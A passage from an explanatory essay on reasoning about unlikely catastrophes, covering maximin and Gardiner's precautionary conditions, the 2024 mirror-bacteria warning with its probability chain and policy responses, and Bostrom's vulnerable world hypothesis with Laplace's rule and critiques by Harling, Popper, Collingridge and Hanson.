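In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The rule can be applied without probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. If one option will yield either 6 or 7 units of value and another either 5 or 15, maximin requires choosing the first, even when the 5 is very unlikely.

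Maximin does not always favour the remedy either. Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying and that iron acetate might save. He values the dead lake at −12 and the chemical's harm to animals at −5.

| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst result is −12 and the chemical's is −17. Minimax regret compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. Under this rule, adding the chemical is better, because it can fall short by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by as much as 7. People who agree to be cautious may therefore still disagree about which choice is cautious.

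Gardiner, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, held that maximin is sound only under four conditions. The table applies these conditions to two possible precautions against grey goo, based on the disputes described above.

| Gardiner's condition | Ban only free-living replicators | Ban all nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Met | Met |
| People care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees | Met, if manufacturers do not need replicators | Not met, because of medicine and other uses |
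| The rejected options could have unacceptable results | Met | Met |
| The threat is realistic | Disputed | Disputed |

The third condition also implies that the chosen option's worst result is acceptable, so a precaution that might itself cause a catastrophe does not qualify. This answers part of Manson's objection. The fourth condition excludes possibilities that nobody has a reason to believe, whether they concern the activity or the precaution.

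Much then depends on what "realistic" means. The philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle covers only plausible threats. He asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based for example on precedent or consistency with what is known, but he allows that a plausible threat can be almost certain not to happen. By that standard, grey goo was arguably a plausible threat in 1986, because bacteria were a precedent for self-replication. A reader persuaded by Smalley would have disagreed.

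The philosopher Stephen Clarke observes that Gardiner's conditions define a version of the precautionary principle that covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution usually have in mind. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that this version captures what people mean by precaution, arguing that a handful of safety practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than any single rule. For nanomachines, Gardiner's version supports a ban on building free-living replicators if the threat is realistic, but it does not support Joy's wish to close down broad areas of research that have valuable uses.

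## Mirror bacteria, a danger described before the organism exists

Nobody has built a mirror bacterium or a free-living nanomachine, but biologists can test far more claims about the bacterium because chemists already make many of the molecules it would consist of. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including humans, and said that nobody should create them. They gave no probability, but many researchers, funders and official bodies have since agreed with them.

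### What a mirror organism would be

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of every such molecule. On its own, it should work as well as its natural counterpart. But organisms recognise, digest and attack each other with molecules that have to fit together, and a mirror organism's molecules would mostly not fit those of existing life.

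Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so mirror life could come only from a laboratory. There is therefore no natural record of mirror bacteria from which to judge their danger, whereas cosmic rays have long caused collisions like those in colliders without disaster.

Early enthusiasts thought a mirror organism would be safe because it would not interact with other life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it as a self-contained sandbox for experiments. The 2024 warning, which Church signed, concludes that the same property would make a mirror bacterium dangerous, because its natural enemies would be unable to keep it in check.

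### The warning, link by link

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, make an argument that comes down to five claims:

1. Scientists could eventually make a mirror bacterium.
2. It could grow outside the laboratory.
3. Immune systems and predators would largely fail to stop it.
4. It could spread through many ecosystems and infect many species.
5. Nobody could then remove it.

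Chemists have already made large working mirror proteins and long pieces of mirror DNA. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* reports that laboratories have also built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. But nobody has assembled a living cell, normal or mirror, from non-living parts, so the claim that someone could make a mirror cell is an extrapolation from the pace of research. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that it would take 10 to 30 years and cost about half a billion dollars.

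The evidence on growth comes from ordinary bacteria. Some nutrients have no handedness, and a mirror bacterium should be able to use them as easily as its natural counterpart does. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, report that the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on some of these nutrients, and that soil, fresh water and animal tissue contain enough of them to live on. They expect a mirror bacterium to grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria, which can also eat the more plentiful nutrients that have a handedness, but nobody has seen the two compete for food. They also say researchers still need to find out whether substances in natural environments would poison a mirror bacterium.

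The third claim has the most direct evidence. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to each other, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill most bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, because the cell could not read their genes. The claim is still an extrapolation from single molecules to a living cell inside an animal. Some defences do not depend on handedness. Certain immune cells will swallow latex beads and asbestos, for example, and attack what they swallow with reactive chemicals that would also damage a mirror bacterium.

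How much those remaining defences would help depends on how they combine, which Cooper and Sweere consider uncertain. Suppose an immune response has four components, each with an independent 50% chance of working against a mirror bacterium. If any one of them is enough to clear the infection, the host has a 94% chance of being protected (1 − 0.5⁴). If all four must work, the chance is 6% (0.5⁴).

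Rare inherited immune disorders give some indication of how dangerous mirror bacteria could be. In one group of disorders, many of the receptors that detect microbes fail to signal, and in another disorder cells cannot display fragments of microbes properly. Each kills 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere think reversed handedness would impair more of the immune system than either does, though they admit the analogy is imperfect.

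There is little direct evidence on how mirror bacteria would spread. In one experiment, researchers could still read a piece of mirror DNA after a year in pond water, whereas ordinary DNA lasted a day. This shows that natural enzymes are bad at breaking down mirror molecules, but a living mirror cell might not last as long, because drying and heat kill cells of either handedness. A population grows only if births outnumber deaths, and nobody has measured either rate for a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues argue by analogy with invasive species, which can multiply in unfamiliar surroundings if they have left their predators behind.

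The last claim rests partly on experience with other microbes and partly on ecology. A few existing antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, but antibiotics normally rely on the patient's immune system to help clear the infection. Outside the clinic, scientists might release a mirror virus that preys on the bacteria. But in a well-mixed population, a specialist predator dies out before it kills all its prey, so some bacteria would survive. In the online magazine *The Debrief*, Hanks quotes the technical report behind the *Science* article as giving such viruses "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

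### What happens when the links are multiplied

A chain of claims holds only if every link does. Its probability is the chance of the first link, times the chance of the second if the first holds, times the chance of the third if the first two hold, and so on:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The table shows the result when all five factors are the same.

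| Probability of each link, given the earlier ones | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.001% |

Two people who give each of the five steps 80% and 50% may feel they roughly agree, but their estimates for the whole chain differ by a factor of about ten. No experiment has established any of the five numbers. The biochemist Michael Kay, one of the 38, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

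Multiplying guesses can make the danger look too small. The most common mistake is to estimate the probability of each claim as if it didn't depend on whether the earlier claims are true. Suppose there is an even chance that reversed handedness defeats nearly all biological defences. If it does, claims 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it does not, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each claim is 50% likely, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct figure is (0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³), or 36.5%, because the three claims tend to be true or false together.

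A sceptic can also lower the estimate just by describing the chain in more detail. Someone who gives every uncertain step 80% will get 33% from five steps and 11% after splitting each step in two, although nothing about the bacteria has changed. The chain also covers only one route to disaster. Adamala and colleagues think even a mirror bacterium with few hosts, confined to a few ecosystems, could do unprecedented and irreversible harm, so an estimate of the total risk has to include that probability too.

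The product can also be too large. If people say 80% for each of five links when they should have said 40%, they get about 33% when the right answer is about 1%. In this case one group of scientists assessed every link, so any tendency to exaggerate could have affected all of them.

A missing link has the same effect. The list above leaves out escape from the laboratory, and if the chance of escape were 10%, the 33% would become 3.3%. Success at one link may also make the next less likely. Cooper and Sweere expect the first mirror microbes to be fragile, so anyone who estimated the chance of growth with a hardy strain in mind would guess too high, though Cooper and Sweere also think scientists could overcome the fragility. Finally, the product doesn't include the chance that the whole argument is unsound, the problem Ord and colleagues raised about colliders.

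A chain of events can never be more probable than its least probable link. If a critic showed that immune systems have at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing against mirror bacteria, the probability of the whole chain would also be at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the other numbers were. Adamala and colleagues invited challenges of this kind and said they would reconsider if compelling evidence emerged.

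### Objections, and the benefits at stake

Some chemists soon argued in a letter to *Science* that the immune system might recognise mirror versions of glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells. Cooper, who signed the original warning, and Sweere now accept that some receptors bind mirror molecules weakly and that some immune cells may respond to the fats or repeating patterns on a mirror bacterium, but they regard these as exceptions. No published experiment has shown whether these exceptions, combined with other defences, would be enough to protect anyone.

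Reversed handedness would also disable many of the tools that disease-causing bacteria use to stick to our cells and invade them. Cooper and Sweere accept this but doubt that it would protect us much. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut without such tools, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could do harm just by multiplying.

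Other critics object to the policy more than to the biology. Some scientists consider the danger too theoretical to justify bans. Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror enzymes, proposed guidelines for synthetic organisms of either handedness. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher worried about public narratives that go further than the science, and preferred a few narrow red lines to a broad global framework.

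The main practical benefit proposed for mirror bacteria is manufacturing. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and mirror bacteria might produce them in bulk, as ordinary bacteria already produce insulin. Speakers at a Japanese symposium covered in *Mirror life at the crossroads* also hoped for durable antibodies and mirror silk. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion for focusing mostly on the dangers.

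The World Health Organization says in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that chemical synthesis could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine without any living cell. If so, society would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. It would lose more if synthesis stays expensive, but still far less than by giving up the molecules themselves. Adamala and colleagues therefore proposed new restrictions only on mirror organisms and a few components that would bring someone close to making one, and none on most mirror molecules.

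### Official responses in 2025 and 2026

In the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), an expert roundtable drew much the same distinction and cautioned that rules that ignored it could stifle useful research. The table lists the main responses since the warning. RAND's *Mirror Life* comes from an American research institute.

| Date | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Roundtable convened by the UK government | Prevent replicating mirror organisms, but protect research on components |
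| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms |
| September 2025 | Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety | Mirror bacteria could pose serious risks; applied research on mirror molecules should continue |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, a funder | No money for work towards creating mirror organisms |
| February 2026 | WHO | Few foreseeable benefits; pre-empt the risks while there is time |
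| February 2026 | One Chinese and one American policy organisation | Nobody should ever create such organisms |
| March 2026 | UN Scientific Advisory Board | Clear red lines and a dedicated global forum |
| July 2026 | RAND | The United States should try to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life |

These are all recommendations, except for the funder's decision about its own money. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Scientists and regulators met again in Singapore on 28 September, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news.

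The bodies in the table also did not all assess the danger independently. For example, WHO bases its account largely on the 2024 analysis and repeats its estimate of at least a decade. Agreement among eight organisations that read the same report is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate investigations would be.

The agreement is not complete. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), a University of Kent meeting report, records that some people see a self-replicating mirror system as an attractive platform for medicine or manufacturing, while others see it as a red line.

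### Agreeing to hold back without agreeing on a number

People can reach the same decision from very different probabilities if those probabilities are all on the same side of the break-even point. Suppose that giving up mirror bacteria would cost the world $100 billion in lost benefits, and that the catastrophe would kill a billion people. If each life is valued at $100,000, the deaths amount to a $100 trillion loss, and restraint is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks restraint would remove a 30% risk and someone who thinks it would remove a 1% risk should both support it.

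This differs from the mugger's offer because a small enough probability would reverse the decision here. Most people put the probability above that threshold because they can follow each step of the mechanism, and measurements support parts of it. It is also hard to name a comparable catastrophe that mirror bacteria would prevent. A government might claim to need them to prepare defences, but Adamala and colleagues answer that scientists can study immune reactions and detection methods using mirror molecules alone. Because there is little to gain from the organism, the case comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning.

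Waiting also does little harm because it still allows research that could prove the warning wrong, which heeding the polywater scare would have prevented. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror food to learn how a mirror bacterium would cope with ordinary food. Nobody could undo a release, but scientists can lift the restrictions later if the results are reassuring.

Timing probably helped as well. Brookhaven had almost finished its collider when it commissioned a safety report, and the Manhattan Project was racing to win a war, but no company or government had invested much in mirror bacteria. Several of the scientists who signed the warning were giving up an ambition to make them one day, but they had no factory or product to lose. Most of the group had also been sceptical of the danger at first, which makes it less likely that they found a danger because they expected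 one.

That advantage may not last. The UN board expects mirror life to become cheaper and easier to make, so more people could make it, and restraint works only if nearly all of them take part. Suppose ten countries could each make a mirror bacterium, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If one country agrees not to try, the chance falls only to 37%, but if all ten agree, it falls to zero. RAND's strategy therefore starts with the major scientific powers, especially China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. It recommends doing the work openly, because secrecy could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent.

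## Bostrom's urn and inventions nobody has thought of

Nobody can set out, step by step, how a technology that nobody has thought of yet might cause a catastrophe, as biologists could for mirror bacteria. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests reasoning about such technologies by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

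Humanity has drawn many white balls and some grey ones, but no black ball so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. Inventions have destroyed civilisations before, but those inventions came from other societies. European ships and weapons, for example, devastated the indigenous societies of the Americas and Australia.

### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

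In Bostrom's story, Szilard cannot keep the discovery secret. If he asks colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen, and if he tells them, he spreads the knowledge. Even if the US government bans nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists will guess the reason, and scientists abroad will make the discovery themselves. After the first few cities are destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, but they could not find every piece. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, order collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns if civilisation recovers.

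Very few people would have to want this. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, far more than the several hundred cities with over a million inhabitants.

The story shows that people in 1933 had no control over how hard nuclear weapons would be to make and no way of knowing, but it doesn't show that an easy route to such destruction exists in nature. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) uses real chemistry to describe an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that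 spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this implausible until they understood the chemistry, and then it would be easy to do.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

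- Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

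Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, but still far short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks that even people who distrust surveillance or world government would accept them to prevent losses on this scale. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but someone who accepts it need not expect extinction.

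He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use a devastating technology | Nuclear weapons, if whoever strikes first could disarm the other side |
| 2b | A great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
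| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it because they wrongly expect the benefits to outweigh the costs | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how powerful it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

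Type 0 covers only bad luck, not failures to cooperate. Suppose that in 1945 physicists had calculated a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years to determine whether it would. The Manhattan Project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway because they feared a German bomb. Bostrom would class that as Type 2a, because competition would have pushed them into accepting the risk.

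Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### What a record without a black ball is worth

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that no statistical analysis can settle the hypothesis until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn. But a long run of safe draws might help people estimate the danger over the next century, and Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to do so.

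Let *f* be the fraction of balls that are black, and suppose that before any draws every value of *f* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The urn is so large that removing balls does not change *f*. For a given *f*, the chance that *n* draws in a row are all safe is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of *f* gives:

∫₀¹ (1 − *f*)ⁿ d*f* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance that *n* + *m* draws are all safe is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the first *n* draws were safe, the chance that the next *m* are safe too is the second figure divided by the first, or (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws is therefore:

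1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is 1,000/2,001, or just under 50%. The second chance is so high because, on these assumptions, 1,000 safe draws justify 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 balls in 1,000 are black. If even one in 1,000 were black, a black ball would be likely in another 1,000 draws.

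### What counts as a draw

Nobody has counted the draws. Robert Harling's *A toy model for technological existential risk* (2020) applied the rule to the next century using several substitutes for a count. In his version, a black ball causes human extinction.

| What counts as one draw | Safe draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
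| A year in the last 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output, since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

When there are many draws, the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones. It therefore hardly changes if each draw is a million dollars of output instead of a billion, but it changes enormously if draws are measured by output instead of years, because at 2% annual growth the world would produce nearly ten times as much in the next century as it has since 1750. Harling advised against taking the model too literally, and concluded only that a harmless past is weak grounds for confidence if far more invention lies ahead.

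With few draws, the answer also depends on how much invention counts as one draw. If all of past invention is one draw and the next century is another, the rule gives 1/3. Splitting each into 1,000 draws raises the answer to about 1/2, although the history is the same. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a modified rule for estimates over time in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*.

Engler and Fischer (2024) argue in *Drawing blanks and winning* that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is correct, somebody needs to assess the catastrophic risk that comes with human ingenuity. Anyone who does this by extrapolating from the record of past inventions has to decide what to count, and Harling's table shows how much the assessment can depend on that decision.

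### How much the starting assumption matters

Before any draws, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the first ball is black. The online discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticises the rule for starting this high, which tends to make it overestimate the chance of events that have never happened. One way to start lower is to give more weight to small values of *f*. If the starting chance is 1/*k*, a simple version of this changes the formula to *m*/(*n* + *m* + *k* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2.

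The rule also gives zero probability to an urn without black balls, so it cannot be used to test the vulnerable world hypothesis. However long the safe record, the chance of a black ball approaches 1 as *m* grows. A commenter on Harling's post objected that he would give some probability to an urn with none. The table shows how such changes affect the answer for *n* = *m* = 1,000.

| Assumption before any draws | Chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws |
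|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 50% |
| The first ball has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being black | 33% |
| The first ball has a 1-in-a-million chance of being black | 0.1% |
| 1% chance that there are no black balls, otherwise Laplace's rule | 4.5% |
| 50% chance that there are no black balls, otherwise Laplace's rule | 0.05% |

The record is identical in every row, yet the highest answer is 1,000 times the lowest.

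In the last row, 1,000 safe draws raise the probability of an urn with no black balls from 50% to 99.9%. The rise is so large because the alternative is an urn in which any fraction of black balls was equally likely, so black balls were probably common. If the alternative were instead an urn in which one ball in a million is black, it would produce 1,000 safe draws 99.9% of the time, and the probability of no black balls would stay close to 50%. The result in the last row therefore doesn't contradict Bostrom's view that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. As with the failure-free machine in the first section, the safe record limits how common black balls can be but cannot rule them out, and the hypothesis is true if the urn contains even one.

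### Are the draws alike?

The calculation also treats every draw as equally dangerous. A stone axe or a steam engine could not have killed a billion people, so the fact that neither did tells us little about engineered diseases. If only ten inventions so far were powerful enough to count and the next century brings ten more, Laplace's rule gives a 10/21, or 48%, chance that at least one of the new ones causes a catastrophe, but this estimate is based on almost no evidence.

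Draws may also be safer than the model implies, because people can sometimes recognise a danger before they create it, as the biologists did with mirror bacteria. Bostrom allows for this by giving the balls textures that offer clues to their colour. He also imagines many people reaching into the urn at once, and elastic bands joining some of the balls, since one invention can bring others with it.

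Nielsen disagrees with people who argue that any easy way to destroy everything would already have happened by chance, because chance explores possibilities very slowly. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that natural processes have tried only a tiny share of them in billions of years. Someone who understood water well could search directly for a dangerous arrangement. This doesn't suggest that one exists, but it makes nature's safety record less reassuring about things people design on purpose than it was about particle collisions.

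The observation selection effect that weakened the evidence from colliders matters less here, because most people would survive an event that barely met Bostrom's threshold, and they could record it. The effect still hides any invention that would have killed everyone.

Close calls are also evidence, but a count of safe draws leaves them out. Bostrom cites President Kennedy's belief that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war. He also notes that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. If Kennedy was right, a nuclear war that might have met the threshold for devastation was quite likely, and the record of safe draws is due in good part to luck.

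### The limits of foresight

The main difficulty is that nobody can describe the inventions in question, and better data would not change that. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know. Someone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. If Popper was right, no committee of experts can draw up a complete list of black balls in advance.

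Popper's argument also applies to anyone who claims that the urn holds no catastrophic inventions. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Popper's argument does leave room for some kinds of prediction. People can say what would happen under given conditions, as biologists do for mirror bacteria, and known laws of nature limit what any invention could do. These limits may not be very comforting. Nielsen calculates that the energy released by a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so the price of energy would not have stopped Bostrom's easy nukes.

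The philosopher Kyle Stanford draws a related conclusion from the history of science, that today's theories probably have rivals nobody has thought of. Scientists have repeatedly known of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, when the same evidence supported very different theories that nobody had yet conceived. For example, the evidence that led people to accept Newton's mechanics gave equally strong support to the theories that later replaced it. Virmajoki (2022), in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, extends the point to forecasting and argues that people may be unable to imagine some of the most important alternatives to the present.

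This claim is stronger than saying that something unknown might exist, because it rests on a historical pattern. It is a good reason not to treat a list of known dangers as complete. But a new theory need not lead to a new weapon. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, because later theories give nearly the same results at everyday speeds and sizes. The pattern also suggests that there are ways to prevent disasters that nobody has thought of, so we can't infer from it alone whether surprises will help or harm.

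Virmajoki also discusses some philosophers' demand that anyone who claims science could have been radically different should produce the alternative. Demanding the same of people who warn about black balls would be dangerous, since they could fully meet the demand only by finding one. Nielsen admits that scientists, himself included, are tempted to look for black balls, but thinks they should resist.

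### Reserving probability for the unknown

Someone who accepts that their list is incomplete can set aside some probability for "something else". The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have examined how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of possibilities they had not considered.

Suppose that in 1930 someone thinks war has a 6% chance of devastating civilisation within a century, disease a 3% chance, and a cause nobody has thought of a 1% chance. She then hears about the nuclear chain reaction. The simplest response is to take the probability of a nuclear disaster out of the 1% and keep war twice as likely as disease. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. Steele and Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality does not require this in general, because a new possibility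 can change how likely the old ones seem. In this example, the chain reaction makes war much more dangerous and has little to do with disease, so the two-to-one ratio should change.

One can therefore reserve probability for the unknown, but no general rule determines how to use it later, and there is no good way to test whether the amount is right. To judge how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, one has to know how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and "a cause nobody has thought of" is too vague a hypothesis for anyone to work that out. The history of unpleasant surprises gives some guidance, but that history is short.

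A reserve is also hard to act on, because nobody can estimate how much a specific defence would reduce an unspecified danger. It mainly supports precautions that would help in many kinds of disaster, such as food stocks or a reliable way for governments to communicate in a crisis.

### Acting early or acting late

The historian of science David Collingridge described a further problem, which arises after people have thought of a technology. Control is easiest early on, but nobody then knows enough about the technology's harms to choose the right controls. By the time the harms are clear, companies and users depend on the technology and resist control.

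The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares this dilemma with several decades of later experience. It concludes that the tension is real but that history refutes the extreme claim that adequate control is impossible. One reason is that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but its pollutants still follow known chemistry. Failures in civil aviation and nuclear power are less predictable, yet operators have kept deaths low by building in several layers of safety and learning from smaller incidents. Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of a technology that would be hard to control.

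These successes are less reassuring about a black ball. Regulators typically act after harm has begun. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started to clean them up. The article notes that this approach works only if nature is forgiving and the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also finds that people have managed risks less well when a technology causes harm in a new way. An invention like easy nukes might leave no time to learn from the first accidents.

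Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a reason to keep decisions reversible and to look for likely harms before anyone has invested much. It does not justify restricting every new technology, since early restrictions may rest on mistaken fears.

### From the urn to surveillance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop developing technology, but he calls a complete halt unrealistic and says that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

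They could also try to change people's motives, but this would do little to reduce Type 1 dangers. Suppose the number of malicious people needed to devastate civilisation with a new invention is somewhere between 1 person and 10 million people, with each factor of ten equally likely. If there are 8,000 such people, they would be enough across 3.9 of the seven factors of ten. Halving their number to 4,000 reduces this to 3.6, so the risk falls by only about 8%. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.

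That leaves much better preventive policing and much stronger global governance. Policing would deal with individuals who want to cause destruction, and governance with states that have an incentive to cause it or that refuse to police their own citizens. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

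Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear threat could be a mistake. A blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication, while a surveillance system would take years to build. States might therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, although he accepts that this would make oppression more likely.

Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis adds a reason for stronger surveillance and governance, to be weighed against the familiar objections to them. He does not recommend the panopticon all things considered. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This differs from Pascal's wager, where even a tiny probability is enough. But the reason is hard to weigh, because there is so little evidence about that probability and no record of safe inventions could bring it close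 to zero.

### Hanson's objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, Hanson (2018) asked for evidence for the often-made claim that technology lets small groups do more and more damage. He had not seen a data series that showed this for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an index of weapons' lethality rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that assault rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar.

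The lack of a trend is evidence against a steady approach to a Type 1 vulnerability, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump to one. Even if easy nukes had been possible, a graph of weapons available to individuals would have shown nothing unusual in 1932. Cost figures can also mislead because, as a commenter on Hanson's post observed, a thief does not pay what it cost to develop a weapon.

Hanson also borrows the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and argues that if policymakers focus on extreme and unlikely scenarios that favour more government, they should give equal attention to those that favour less. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and global governance because he considers them well known. Hanson answers that futurists should look for new downsides as well as new benefits. He adds that existing institutions may handle extreme scenarios especially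 badly, and mentions the response to nanotechnology as a case worth studying.

Someone can accept this objection without rejecting the urn. Hanson wants people to improve the quality of governance before they give it more power.

### When the precaution is itself a danger

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe. Such a state would have to suppress dissent to survive, and many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments caused within their own borders. None of these events killed 15% of the world's population, but the governments responsible each ruled only part of the world. In terms of Hansson's tests (see the section on nanomachines), the precaution has an opposite effect that is at least as plausible as the intended one.

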